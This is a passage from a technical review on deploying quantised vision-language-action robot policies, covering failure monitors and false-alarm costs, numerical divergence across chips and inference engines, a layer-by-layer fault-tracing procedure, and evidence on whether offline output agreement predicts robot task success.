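The ranking can change with the policy and the task. STAC, which is also part of Agia's Sentinel, did no better than chance in this comparison. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests on physical robots with X-VLA, a smaller policy, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.18 on one task to 0.98 on another. A company choosing a monitor therefore has to test it on its own robot.

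Some of what activation monitors detect is visible to any model that sees the images. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which Physical Intelligence built π0.5, before it had learned any robot actions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 on π0.5. Learning to act seems to have made the activations more informative, but the main advantage of reading them is that the policy already computes them, whereas an outside monitor would have to run a second model with 3 billion parameters. Park and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that judged the video. It took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.712, while their own monitor took 0.001 seconds and scored 0.843.

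### What false alarms cost

Researchers often test monitors on equal numbers of successes and failures, but a useful robot succeeds much more often than it fails. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts. A monitor that catches 64% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes, as the progress probe did in simulation, would catch 32 failures and raise about 48 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false.

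Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on how long each kind of error takes to deal with. If a worker needs one minute to check an alarm and ten minutes to clean up a missed failure, the 50 failures take 500 minutes without a monitor. With one, workers spend 180 minutes cleaning up the 18 missed failures and 80 minutes checking the 80 alarms, for a total of 260. If a missed failure takes only two minutes to clean up, the monitor raises the total from 100 minutes to 116.

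When a robot handles knives or works near people, the consequences of a missed failure can be far worse than lost time. Gu and colleagues make this point in favour of SAFE, which misses fewer failures than the monitors they compare it with. But frequent false alarms are also risky, because workers may start to ignore the alarms.

### Thresholds for a quantised policy

Quantisation can move a monitor's scores without making the policy any worse, and each monitor is sensitive to it in a different way:

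- **Progress probes:** An error that adds 0.05 to the probe's estimate makes the alarm in the mug example go off one second earlier. If the quantised policy also hesitates more, so that successful attempts take 22 seconds instead of 20, the old schedule makes normal attempts look late.
- **VLA-FAIL:** The distance score magnifies errors in numbers that hardly varied in training. A rounding error of 0.03 adds 9 to the squared distance if the standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.0009 if it is 1. Engineers should therefore recompute μ and Σ with the deployed model.
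- **MIND:** A feature counts as active whenever its value is above zero, however weak it is. A tiny rounding error can therefore switch a feature on or off in the record, and weak features were the ones that quantisation damaged most in language models.
- **SAFE:** The running total also accumulates errors. If rounding adds 0.01 to each step's number, the score is 2 points higher after 200 steps.

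Engineers can reset the thresholds as described earlier, using the quantised policy's own successful attempts. About 100 such attempts would keep a single outlier from setting the threshold. Engineers also need some failed attempts to check how many the monitor catches.

None of the five papers reports a test on an embedded robot computer or with a quantised policy. The published running times were measured on desktop and workstation GPUs: an RTX 3090 for SAFE, an RTX 5090 for VLA-FAIL, and an RTX A6000 for progress probes and Hide-and-Seek. VLA-FAIL lengthened each π0.5 call from 77 to 78 milliseconds on the RTX 5090.

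A robot's computer is slower, but even MIND adds little work. Its SAE for one layer of π0.5's language model has 8,192 features, and each activation has 2,048 numbers, so encoding 800 positions takes about 13 billion multiplications, less than 1% of what the language model needs. The monitor also needs an inference engine that exposes the right activations, and that requirement is harder to meet.

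## Tracing a fault that appears only on the device

When a robot fails on a scene that the reference model handles correctly, the cause can be ordinary rounding, a mistake in the engine, or code that altered the camera image before the model received it. Engineers can usually tell these causes apart by running both models on the same input and comparing them stage by stage.

### Why the same weights can give different results

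One reason is the order in which a chip adds numbers. Half precision (fp16) can store every whole number up to 2,048 but only even ones from there to 4,096. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2,048. The position of the brackets then changes the answer:

- (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048
- 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Each number in a layer's output is a sum of many products, often thousands. Chips divide these additions among parallel circuits in different ways, which changes how the sums are rounded, so two chips can get different results from identical weights and inputs. Many chips add in 32-bit floating point to reduce the rounding error. Sums of whole numbers are then rounded only above 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

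Adding integers in a different order gives the same sum unless it overflows, meaning it exceeds the largest number the chip can store. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) used this to study kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Chen ran an 8-bit language model with 1.7 billion parameters on one GPU and changed only the kernel that multiplies 8-bit matrices. Given identical inputs, the old and new kernels must reach the same integer sums, which they then multiply by the quantisation scales and round.

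The two kernels gave different results in 188 of 196 layers. Only about five numbers in a million differed, and none by more than one rounding step. Even so, the model continued each of 64 texts differently depending on which kernel it used.

Overflow can cause much larger errors. Integers can overflow, as Khatri's fp16 activations did. Chen notes that some PC processors multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in pairs, storing each sum as a 16-bit integer that can't exceed 32,767. With unsigned activations, which can be as high as 255, two products of 200 × 100 should add up to 40,000, but such a processor records 32,767.

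Kernels can also contain bugs, and an engine may have no kernel for an operation. The converter may then stop with an error message, or the engine may run the operation on the slower CPU without a warning. In *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021), unsupported operations were the most common conversion fault, at 31.3%. Faults without an error message are harder to notice. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues examined 200 reported problems with ONNX converters in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), and a third of the failures involved models that converted but computed the wrong thing.

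Finally, the two models may receive different inputs. A phone's code may differ from the training code in how it decodes a JPEG file, resizes the image or scales the pixel values.

### Where devices and engines disagree

In an early study, most of the disagreement between phones came from the images. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues placed five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures with each. One MobileNetV2 classifier then labelled all the photos. Its accuracy was between 59 and 64% for every phone, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures, it labelled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's wrongly. Changing only the photos' file format produced such disagreements in 9.7% of cases, and processing the raw photos with two different image programs produced them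 in 14.1%.

To test the processors, the team sent identical image files to five other phones. Only 0.64% of the images got conflicting labels, and the phones fell into two groups. Within each group, the confidences were identical. Checksums showed that the two groups had decoded the JPEG files into different pixels. The disagreement disappeared with PNG files, so JPEG decoding, not the processors, appeared to be the cause.

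This result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one small classifier, and the exact agreement between different processors suggests that the phones ran much the same arithmetic. Quantised models on phone accelerators are less consistent. Kolawole, Busoye and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence per Iteration*, tested 280 builds, each a model compiled for one device at one precision. The devices included Snapdragon phones, NVIDIA Jetsons and data-centre GPUs. Every build ran without an error message, but 94 computed wrong answers. On 10 of 13 Snapdragon devices, the standard 8-bit build of a maze-solving model kept less than half of the full-precision model's accuracy.

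These were looped models, which apply the same layers to their own output many times. Each repetition can add to a fault, so the failure rate is probably lower for models that apply each layer once.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared five larger chips, made for data centres and desktop computers. They assembled 100,000 test networks from parts of about 4,000 real models and ran them with random inputs. They counted two outputs as equal if each pair of corresponding numbers differed by at most 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. The disagreement rates cover the 87,840 networks that ran on all five chips.

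| Chip | Operations with hardware support | Networks that disagreed with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 488 | Baseline |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% |

Some of the disagreements came from bugs. On the Apple chip, an operation that adds padding around a tensor overwrote existing values when the padding was very large. Another operation silently changed "not a number" to zero, which would hide an earlier failure from an engineer. Compilation caused further errors. About 1.1% of the networks that had given matching results on every chip gave different results on the Apple and Huawei chips after compilation. Randomly assembled networks use rare operations and extreme values more often than real models do, so the study is better evidence of which errors can occur than of how common they are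 in real models.

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared the outputs of 19 image models on a CPU with those on a GPU, with and without compilation. Of 672 checks, 484 (72.0%) passed. The figures don't support Li's explanation that most of the failures came from tiny numerical differences, because 48 checks failed at the strictest of four tolerances and 44 of them still failed at one a thousand times looser.

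Li's clearest case is an object detector that proposes many overlapping boxes. A later step keeps the box with the highest score and discards those that overlap it. The CPU and GPU results agreed to within 0.00001, but they ordered tied boxes differently and so kept different ones. Sorting the tied boxes by position fixed the problem without changing the network.

Language-model engines also differ most in the processing around the network. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference library, using the same weights and GPU and always choosing the most likely next word. The choice of engine changed scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The largest change was for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, which answered 78.5% of school mathematics problems correctly with the reference library and 61.9% with the engine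 Ollama.

Ollama had added a hidden start marker to every prompt and a penalty for repeated words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Purely numerical differences had smaller effects, the largest of which changed one score by 3.5 points, or seven questions on a 198-question test. A robot has similar settings outside the network, including the configuration key in the warehouse example, and comparing them takes much less work than comparing layers.

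### The procedure

Engineers can trace a fault in six steps:

1. **Fix the input.** Save an input on which the device fails, including the image, the instruction, the state of the robot and any starting noise. Run the device on it several times. If the outputs vary, later comparisons have to allow for that variation.
2. **Compare the preprocessing.** Save the tensor that enters the network on each side. If the two differ, give the device the reference model's tensor. If the fault disappears, its source is in the decoding, resizing, colour order or scaling.
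3. **Compare layer outputs in order.** Give both networks the same tensor and record their activations at matching points. If these agree through to the network's output, check the code that runs after the network.
4. **Find the first large departure.** Look for the earliest layer where the difference is clearly larger than rounding would cause.
5. **Swap one component.** Change the suspected layer's kernel, precision or scale, and leave everything else as it was.
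6. **Retest on the device.** Run the failing input again, along with others that used to work. If the fault remains, undo the swap and return to step 4.

The third step is possible only where the engine exposes its activations.

In Chen's study, the integer sums were identical, so the difference between the kernels had to come from the scales. Chen therefore swapped all 573,440 weight scales for versions rounded to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent and causes no rounding, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters. The two kernels then produced identical text for all eight prompts tested. Chen identified the cause this way but didn't measure how the swap affects the model's accuracy, so it isn't a ready-made repair.

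The 8-bit build of Kolawole and colleagues' maze model failed on two generations of Snapdragon accelerators until the team used half precision for one operation, which encodes positions in the maze. Yet a build for the Galaxy S25 that kept this operation at 16 bits still solved no mazes. Engineers therefore need to retest a repair on every type of device that will use it.

### Where the approach came from

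*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of layer-by-layer tracing for edge devices. The system logs data on a phone, replays the same data through a correct pipeline on a workstation, and compares the two logs. It checks accuracy first, then the layers, and finally runs short tests for particular bugs. One test swaps the red and blue channels of the phone's image. If the image then matches the reference, the phone had the colours in the wrong order.

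The team introduced common preprocessing mistakes one at a time to measure their effect on image classifiers:

| Mistake | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1 to 3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19 |
| Pixel values on the wrong scale | Up to 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 |

ML-EXRAY also revealed two faults in TensorFlow Lite, now LiteRT. The 8-bit versions of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 had an accuracy of 0%. To find out why, the researchers calculated an error for each layer:

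layer error = root-mean-square difference / (largest output − smallest output)

In MobileNetV2, the error jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution. TensorFlow Lite had a slow, simple version of each kernel for debugging. With these, the error stayed below 10% at every layer and the model worked. MobileNetV3 still scored 0% with the simple kernels, and its error peaked at the average-pooling layers, so it had a second fault. The simple kernels helped locate the first fault but were too slow to use as a fix. MobileNetV2 took 21.7 seconds per image with them, instead of 0.1.

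Ordinary logging added little overhead. On a Pixel 4 phone's GPU, it raised the time per image from 16.7 to 19.1 milliseconds and used 3.7 megabytes of memory and 0.41 kilobytes of storage per image. Logging every layer was much slower. It took 14 to 70 seconds and used 44 to 177 megabytes for five 8-bit models. Logging every layer is therefore acceptable on a bench with saved inputs, but not on a robot at work.

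ML-EXRAY checks for a fall in accuracy, which requires labelled data. When a robot fails in one warehouse, engineers have a failing input but not necessarily any labels. Kolawole and colleagues avoid labels by comparing a looped model's activations after two repetitions with those of the full-precision model. They set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.821 for phones and tested it on 72 new builds, where it flagged all 47 broken builds and none of the 24 correct ones. Comparing outputs instead missed 39 of the 47, because a broken build could get most cells of a maze right and still fail to solve it. They leave open whether the check works for diffusion models, which refine noise in steps much as π0.5's action expert does.

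### Deciding when a departure is large

A single limit for all layers doesn't work well, because some layers are much more sensitive to rounding than others. *TTrace* (2025), a method for finding errors in training spread over several computers, runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the smallest relative amount that the number format can represent. It uses the differences between the two runs to estimate how much rounding error to expect at each point.

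Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, use a ratio instead:

R = ‖device − full‖ / ‖low − full‖

Here "full" and "low" are the reference model's activations at full and low precision, and "device" is the activation from the engine being tested. If "low" is 0.05 away from "full" and "device" is 0.06 away, R is 1.2, which rounding could explain. If "device" is 0.5 away, R is 10, and the layer needs a closer look.

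R can stay near 1 even when quantisation itself has broken a robot model. The obvious choice for "low" is a simulated quantised model in PyTorch, but that simulation is then wrong too, so both distances are large. Engineers therefore need to check the lower distance separately. Kolawole and colleagues recommend a full-precision reference for the same reason. When they compared builds with a simulation of the quantised model instead, their check's AUROC fell to 0.756.

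### Why the first layer that differs may not be the cause

In Chen's experiment, nearly every layer differed and none was faulty, so the first difference was no help in finding a fault. Even the first large difference can be misleading, because a correct layer can magnify a small error that it receives. Suppose layer A outputs two numbers and layer B subtracts the second from the first:

| Layer | Reference model | Device, half precision | Largest error |
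|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.04 and 100.00 | 100.0625 and 100.00 | 0.02% |
| B | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 56% |

Half precision can store only multiples of 0.0625 in this range, so the device rounds 100.04 to 100.0625. If the robot closes its gripper when B's output exceeds 0.05, the gripper closes only when the model runs on the device. B has by far the larger relative error, but it subtracts correctly, so running B at higher precision would change nothing unless A's output also became more precise.

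*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which deals with differences between training and inference engines, describes a test for whether a layer inherited an error or added one. Engineers record the input to a layer in one engine and feed it to both engines' versions of that layer. Given the device's input of 100.0625 and 100.00, both versions of B return 0.0625, so B inherited its error. If the outputs had differed, B would have added its own error, and engineers could repeat the test on the operations inside it.

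Some large differences in activations are harmless. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, changing text to lower case drastically altered a text classifier's first activations but did not change its accuracy. Activations can also look completely different because the converter has rotated them, as described earlier. Other faults occur after the last layer, as with Li's tied boxes.

Automatic detectors have the same difficulty. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) includes a simple detector that compares a model's activations with statistics from a fault-free copy. It flagged all 12 faulty models, but also flagged one of three fault-free models, and it located the fault correctly in only 4 of 6 models with a single fault.

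A successful swap is therefore much better evidence of the cause than a large difference. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) located the layers where numerical differences grew most and reran only those at higher precision. This reduced the disagreement, though the effect varied between models and engines. Sometimes there is no single layer to repair. Pape and colleagues compared activations at every layer boundary and found that small differences had built up gradually.

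### What current tools can do

Gu and colleagues, a different group from the one that built SAFE, studied 70 resolved errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular language-model engines. None of the errors produced an error message. About 31% came from the framework around the model, 26% from how developers had written or configured the model, and 25% from kernels. The remaining 19% came from limited precision, without a bug. To find the cause, developers most often changed settings one at a time or wrote a minimal test. In about half the cases, they compared the engine with another one.

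The group's tool, Ekka, automates that comparison. Language-model agents read the code of both engines, match the corresponding parts and write code to line up their activations. They have to do this because one engine may, for example, merge three matrix multiplications that the other performs separately. Ekka then looks for the earliest part where R rises and stays high, so a brief jump doesn't end the search.

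In a test on known errors, Ekka identified the right cause on the first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed. But it needs the source code and activations of both engines, and closed accelerators often provide neither. On those accelerators, engineers have to rely on the vendors' layer-by-layer debuggers and choose the swaps themselves.

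### Which findings apply to the reference model

Whether a finding applies to the reference model depends on which versions reproduce the fault:

| What reproduces the fault | What the finding concerns |
|---|---|
| The reference model with its normal preprocessing | The trained model, and so probably every device |
| The reference model, but only with the device's input tensor | The device's preprocessing |
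| A simulated quantised model, but not the reference model | The quantisation |
| Only the engine on the device | That engine, chip and software version |

In the first two cases, engineers can study the failure in the reference model. For example, if a phone rotates its images, they can run the reference model on a rotated image and use a heatmap to show what the classifier relied on, though the fix belongs in the phone's code. In the last two cases, the finding is not evidence of how the reference model works.

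Simulation doesn't always separate the last two cases. Kolawole and colleagues simulated 46 broken phone builds on an ordinary computer. In 30 cases the simulated model worked, so the phone's toolchain had introduced the fault. In 5 more, the simulated model fell only a few puzzles short. The other 11 also failed in simulation, yet one of these quantised models worked on nearly every other device. Running the same file in a second engine is another useful check. Two of the team's 8-bit models failed in both TensorRT and ONNX Runtime, so the files were probably at fault.

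A fault that appears only on the device can still reveal a weakness in the trained model. When Chen gave both kernels the same preceding text, their next words differed at 4.7% of positions. The rate rose to 34% in the tenth of positions where the top two words had the closest scores, and fell to zero where the gap was wide. Cidon and colleagues likewise found that most photos with conflicting labels had low-confidence predictions. If a robot's decision is this close, a new kernel may correct it in one scene, but a slight change in the light could cause the same mistake in the reference model.

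Engineers can test whether the decision was already fragile by adding random errors to the reference model's activations, about as large as the differences measured on the device. If the output often changes, the decision was fragile, and further training may help more than a different kernel. If the output rarely changes, the device's errors probably follow a pattern that random rounding wouldn't produce, and the engineers should keep looking for a fault in the conversion or the engine.

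## Whether agreement on recorded inputs predicts what the robot does

Before a converted policy moves a robot, engineers can replay recorded inputs through it and compare its actions with the reference model's. This check takes little effort and can't damage anything, whereas every attempt on a physical robot needs a person to watch it and reset the scene. The check catches some serious faults, but once two versions agree closely, the size of the remaining difference poorly predicts how often the robot will succeed.

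### Three measures of agreement

Let A be the reference model's action chunk, written out as one list of numbers, and let B be the deployed model's chunk for the same images and starting noise. Engineers usually report one or more of these measures:

- largest error = max |Bᵢ − Aᵢ|
- relative error = ‖B − A‖ / ‖A‖
- cosine similarity = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Nguyen and colleagues check vla.cpp using the largest error and the relative error, while Ho and colleagues report the largest error and cosine similarity.

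Cosine similarity does not depend on magnitude. If the deployed model doubles every number in the chunk, the cosine similarity is still 1, although the commanded movement is twice as large. The relative error would be 100%.

Cosine similarity can also stay close to 1 when one number in a long list is wrong. A chunk from π0.5 has 70 numbers. Suppose the reference model outputs 0.5 for all of them, and the deployed model outputs 0.7 for one and matches the rest. The cosine similarity is then 0.9989. If the changed number controls the gripper, the error could be enough to make the robot drop an object. The largest error, 0.2, makes the problem much easier to spot.

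The order of the errors matters too. An error of 0.02 that keeps the same sign throughout a chunk shifts the arm slightly to one side. If the sign alternates from one action to the next, the arm shakes, but the largest error and the relative error are the same in both cases.

### How a small error grows

A simple model shows what a replay can't measure. Let dₙ be the distance between the robot's position after n calls and the position it would have reached with the reference model:

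dₙ₊₁ = g × dₙ + e

Suppose each call multiplies the arm's existing displacement by g, and conversion adds a new error e. If the policy corrects for the displacement, g is below 1. With e at 1 millimetre and g at 0.8, the displacement never exceeds 5 millimetres. After 40 calls, it reaches 40 millimetres if g is 1 and 443 millimetres if g is 1.1. A replay measures e but not g, because the recorded images don't change in response to the deployed model's actions.

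On a real robot, g changes from moment to moment. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added the same offset to a policy's actions at two different steps. The robot recovered in one attempt and failed in the other. Changing only the direction of the offset also changed the outcome.

*ActQuant* (2026) gives more direct evidence that errors build up. It compares two ways of rounding a policy to about 2.5 bits per weight. Each rounded policy controlled a simulated robot for 50 attempts, and at every state it reached, the researchers also computed what the 16-bit policy would have done. Early in the attempts, the two rounded policies' errors relative to the 16-bit policy differed by a factor of only 1.13. The difference grew later, and one policy completed 38 of the 50 attempts while the other completed 6.

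### An 8-bit policy that failed on a real arm

The clearest physical example comes from trials that Ho and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran several versions of GR00T N1.7 on a Jetson AGX Orin controlling an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The hardest task was to stack a blue block on a red one. Each version had 20 attempts, and they alternated between versions and used matching block positions.

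Two of the versions came from ModelOpt, NVIDIA's quantisation library. One uses SmoothQuant, which shifts large values from the activations to the weights before rounding both. The other uses AWQ, which reduces the rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest activations.

| Version | Precision | Success | Cosine similarity with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, PyTorch | 16 bits | 70% | Baseline |
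| TensorRT, unquantised | 16 bits | 75% | Not given |
| ModelOpt, SmoothQuant | W8A8 | 30% | 0.99892 (median) |
| ModelOpt, AWQ | W4A16 | 40% | 0.99980 (mean) |
| FoldQuantVLA | W8A8 | 70% | Not given |
| FoldQuantVLA | W4A4 | 65% | 0.99961 (median) |
| FoldQuantVLA, mixed | W4A4, with two kinds of layer at W8A8 | 80% | 0.99988 (median) |

The SmoothQuant version moved so jerkily that the team feared it would damage the hardware and stopped testing it after this task. A success rate would not have shown the jerkiness, since a robot can move this way and still stack the block.

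With 20 attempts per version, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. The SmoothQuant version succeeded 6 times and the reference 14 times. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the AWQ version, which succeeded 8 times, the corresponding probability is about 11%. The versions that scored between 65 and 80% are too close together to rank.

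The 8-bit precision alone can't explain the failure, because FoldQuantVLA's 8-bit version matched the reference. The SmoothQuant version used one fixed scale for each activation tensor, while FoldQuantVLA used a scale for each token. That difference may well matter, but FoldQuantVLA also rotates the activations, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the scales.

Another reason not to judge a policy by its bit width is that two W4A4 versions of π0.5 performed very differently. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rounded the model to W4A4 with a simple rule and no calibration, and it failed every attempt in all four LIBERO suites. The W4A4 version that Ho and colleagues made succeeded in 97% of attempts.

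No cosine similarity threshold separates good versions from bad ones. On the block-stacking task, π0.5 at W4A4 had a median cosine similarity of 0.98994 but succeeded about as often as its own reference. A threshold of 0.999 would have rejected this policy and accepted the AWQ version of GR00T, which failed 12 times out of 20.

Ho and colleagues also compared cosine similarity with success in simulation for 19 versions of four models. The rank correlation was 0.20, which is compatible with no relationship. This is weaker evidence than the robot trials because all 19 versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

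### Twenty times the error, the same success

Bukhari and colleagues tested the relationship on a much larger scale in LoopQ, published in November 2026. They ran four VLAs for more than 180,000 simulated episodes, mostly on an H100, with smaller sets on an L4 and a Jetson AGX Thor. The episodes covered the standard LIBERO tasks and LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, background, wording, object layout, sensor noise or starting pose. Each quantised policy attempted the same altered tasks as its unquantised version, so the original policy's failures didn't count against quantisation.

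The table shows some of their results. The last two columns give the change in success, in percentage points.

| Policy and method | Relative error, recorded inputs | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding, 8 bits | 0.2% | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5, GPTQ, 4 bits | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| π0.5, AWQ, 4 bits | 3.6% | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 4 bits | 3.3% | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 3 bits | 8.8% | −2.5 | −5.3 |
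| GR00T N1.5, GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.5% | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, W4A8 | 15% | −0.2 | −4.2 |

When π0.5 was quantized with plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, the error varied about 20-fold, but success on LIBERO stayed the same. At 4 bits, AWQ and ActQuant had similar errors, but only ActQuant's performance dropped on the altered tasks.

The two largest offline errors in the table go with the two largest losses on LIBERO-plus, so Bukhari and colleagues' conclusion that offline error can't predict failures is a little too strong. An error of 15% is a good reason to investigate, but one version shouldn't be preferred because its error is 0.2% rather than 3.6%. Their offline test was also small, with 16 frames in one comparison for π0.5 and six for GR00T. In the 16-frame test, a single unusual frame raised the average error of plain 4-bit rounding to 12%, although the median was 2%.

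Most of the losses did not show up on the standard LIBERO tasks. QuantVLA's score barely changed there, but on the hardest altered tasks it succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, compared with 56.2% for the unquantised policy. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that small errors change the outcome mainly when the policy's uncertainty is already high, which is rare on familiar tasks. The standard tasks leave out conditions like the skylight in the warehouse example.

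An average over many tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them, which matters if the robot mainly does that task. Ho and colleagues tested GR00T N1.6 on seven simulated tasks, with 200 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 62.2% at 16 bits and 61.2% at W4A4. But its success rate at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 92.5% to 58.0%, while its success rate at closing a drawer rose from 72% to 82%.

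### What recorded inputs leave out

One of the AWQ versions of π0.5 crashed during the LoopQ tests. On a single frame, an activation exceeded the largest value fp16 can store, and the overflow shut down the server that ran the policy. The remaining 68 of the suite's 500 episodes counted as failures, which reduced the score to 84.4%. The policy succeeded in 97.7% of the 432 episodes that did run.

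The offline error of 3.6% did not predict the crash. When the team replayed the frame that caused it, the fault recurred with every AWQ kernel and with no other quantisation method. Replay could therefore reproduce the fault, but only with the right frame. A full run of 2,000 episodes involves about 65,000 calls to the policy, so a few dozen recorded frames are very unlikely to include one that triggers a fault this rare. Logging the largest activation in each layer would give more warning, because a value can come close to the limit on many frames before exceeding it.

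Recordings of successful demonstrations also can't include an arm that fails to move, because the demonstrator always moved it. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out action error with the results of 930 attempts on an SO-101 arm. The policies differed in design and training, none were quantised, and error was measured against a human demonstrator's actions. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and the arm never left its resting position in 96% of those attempts.

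The error predicted success better once an arm had started moving. For SmolVLA, the error's rank correlation with success was −0.81 among attempts in which the arm moved, so lower error went with more success. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a similar tendency across 50 simulated policies, with exceptions. A replay can be more useful if it includes recordings of the deployed policy, especially at starting positions and during failed grasps and recoveries.

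#### Settings that an output comparison doesn't test

Some differences between engines don't appear in a replay. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit file of π0.5 in two engines. The engines scored similarly on LIBERO, but on LIBERO-plus the engine released with ActQuant scored 3.7 points lower than their own engine.

About half of this gap may come from the random noise that π0.5 starts each action chunk from. The team's own engine draws new noise for every call, whereas ActQuant's engine reuses one sample, so a policy that fails to grasp an object may keep repeating the same movement. When the team held the noise constant in its own engine, the score fell by 1.8 points. They consider this test exploratory, and neither part of the gap was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Offline checks normally give both models the same noise, so they cannot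 detect this difference.

The controller can affect the robot's success even more than the engine does. Nguyen and colleagues ran SmolVLA on a Jetson Orin Nano and varied how many actions of each 50-action chunk the simulated robot executed before it received new images. The robot succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it executed 16 actions, but in only 19 when it executed all 50. The network was the same each time, so comparing its outputs on recorded inputs would have shown perfect agreement in both cases.

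#### The same policy on different GPUs

The earlier finding that GPUs gave the same outcome in 90 to 99% of episodes comes from a smaller part of LoopQ, which covers 15 versions of the policies, each with 120 standard episodes and 252 altered tasks per GPU. Average success was also similar across GPUs. At 16 bits, for example, π0.5 completed 87.3% of the altered tasks on the H100, 86.5% on the L4 and 87.3% on the Thor. But with so few tasks, the comparison can confirm a loss only if it is about 5 points or more.

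Similar averages are reassuring when choosing a GPU, but less so when investigating a single failure. If outcomes agree in 90% of episodes, one episode in ten may end differently when the policy runs on another GPU. Some would probably also end differently in a second run on the same GPU.

### Faults that a replay does catch

Replay is good at catching faults that change the actions a lot. Nguyen and colleagues found one in SmolVLA, which rounds the position of each image patch to a whole number and uses that number to look up a stored vector. Their engine calculated positions at a different precision from the reference model, so some rounded to the wrong whole number and retrieved the wrong vector.

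On fixed inputs, the actions differed from the reference model's by up to about 1.97, mostly in the number that controls the gripper, which was enough to turn an "open" command into "close". Matching the reference model's precision reduced the largest difference to below 0.01, and success at one simulated task, putting a soup container in a basket, rose from 2 to 9 out of 10 attempts.

Xu and colleagues found that replay could also track a large change in success rate caused by quantisation. They simulated W4A4 rounding in parts of π0.5's action expert. With 126 layers rounded, the policy succeeded in 7.0% of attempts at LIBERO's Spatial tasks. When they rounded another 41 layers, success rose to 70.5%, presumably because the new errors partly cancelled the old ones. Given the same images and noise from 20 recorded attempts, the version with the additional rounded layers was also closer to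 the reference model.

In one study, rounding the attention layers alone lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, and rounding a group of normalisation layers alone lowered it by 5.5 points. Rounding both groups together lowered it by 97.5 points. Engineers therefore have to test the combination they intend to ship, because testing layers separately can miss a failure this large.

Quantizing one small layer can also cause most of the loss in success. OpenVLA-OFT kept nearly all of its success rate with 8-bit weights, but when its activations were also 8-bit, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 64%, depending on the task suite. Restoring the original precision of just the layer that outputs the actions, which has 28,672 of the model's about 7 billion weights, brought the success rate almost all the way back.

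### Results on Jetson computers

Few studies test both agreement and success on the kind of computer a robot carries. Nguyen and colleagues measured success with vla.cpp on a desktop GPU and two Jetsons. Each number below counts the successes in 200 simulated attempts.

| Policy | RTX 3060 desktop | Jetson AGX Orin | Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitVLA | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Evo-1 | 189 | 191 | 195 |
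| SmolVLA | 181 | 181 | 176 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 192 | 195 | 192 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 173 | 180 | Out of memory |
| GR00T N1.7 | 196 | 197 | Out of memory |
| π0 | 175 | 171 | 161 |

The only sizeable drop is for π0 on the Orin Nano, where the simulated robot executed 50 actions per chunk instead of 32. This setting is a more likely cause than the chip. Software versions also differed between the computers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, but it is evidence that these policies keep working on a Jetson.

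Nguyen and colleagues also quantised GR00T N1.7, though they tested these versions on the desktop GPU. Two 4-bit versions had almost the same relative error, 4.8% and 4.9%, but succeeded in 190 and 195 of 200 attempts. They conclude that error alone doesn't predict success, but a gap of five attempts could easily be chance, so this comparison doesn't establish that.

In a more persuasive test, GR00T N1.7 refined its actions in one step instead of the usual four. This changed the output by 23%, but the policy still succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. A policy can evidently complete a task with quite different movements.

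*Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (Singh, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared offline error with success on a physical robot. The policy, ACT, ran on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. It predicts 100 actions at a time for two SO-101 arms, which lift a beanbag and put it down in a marked area.

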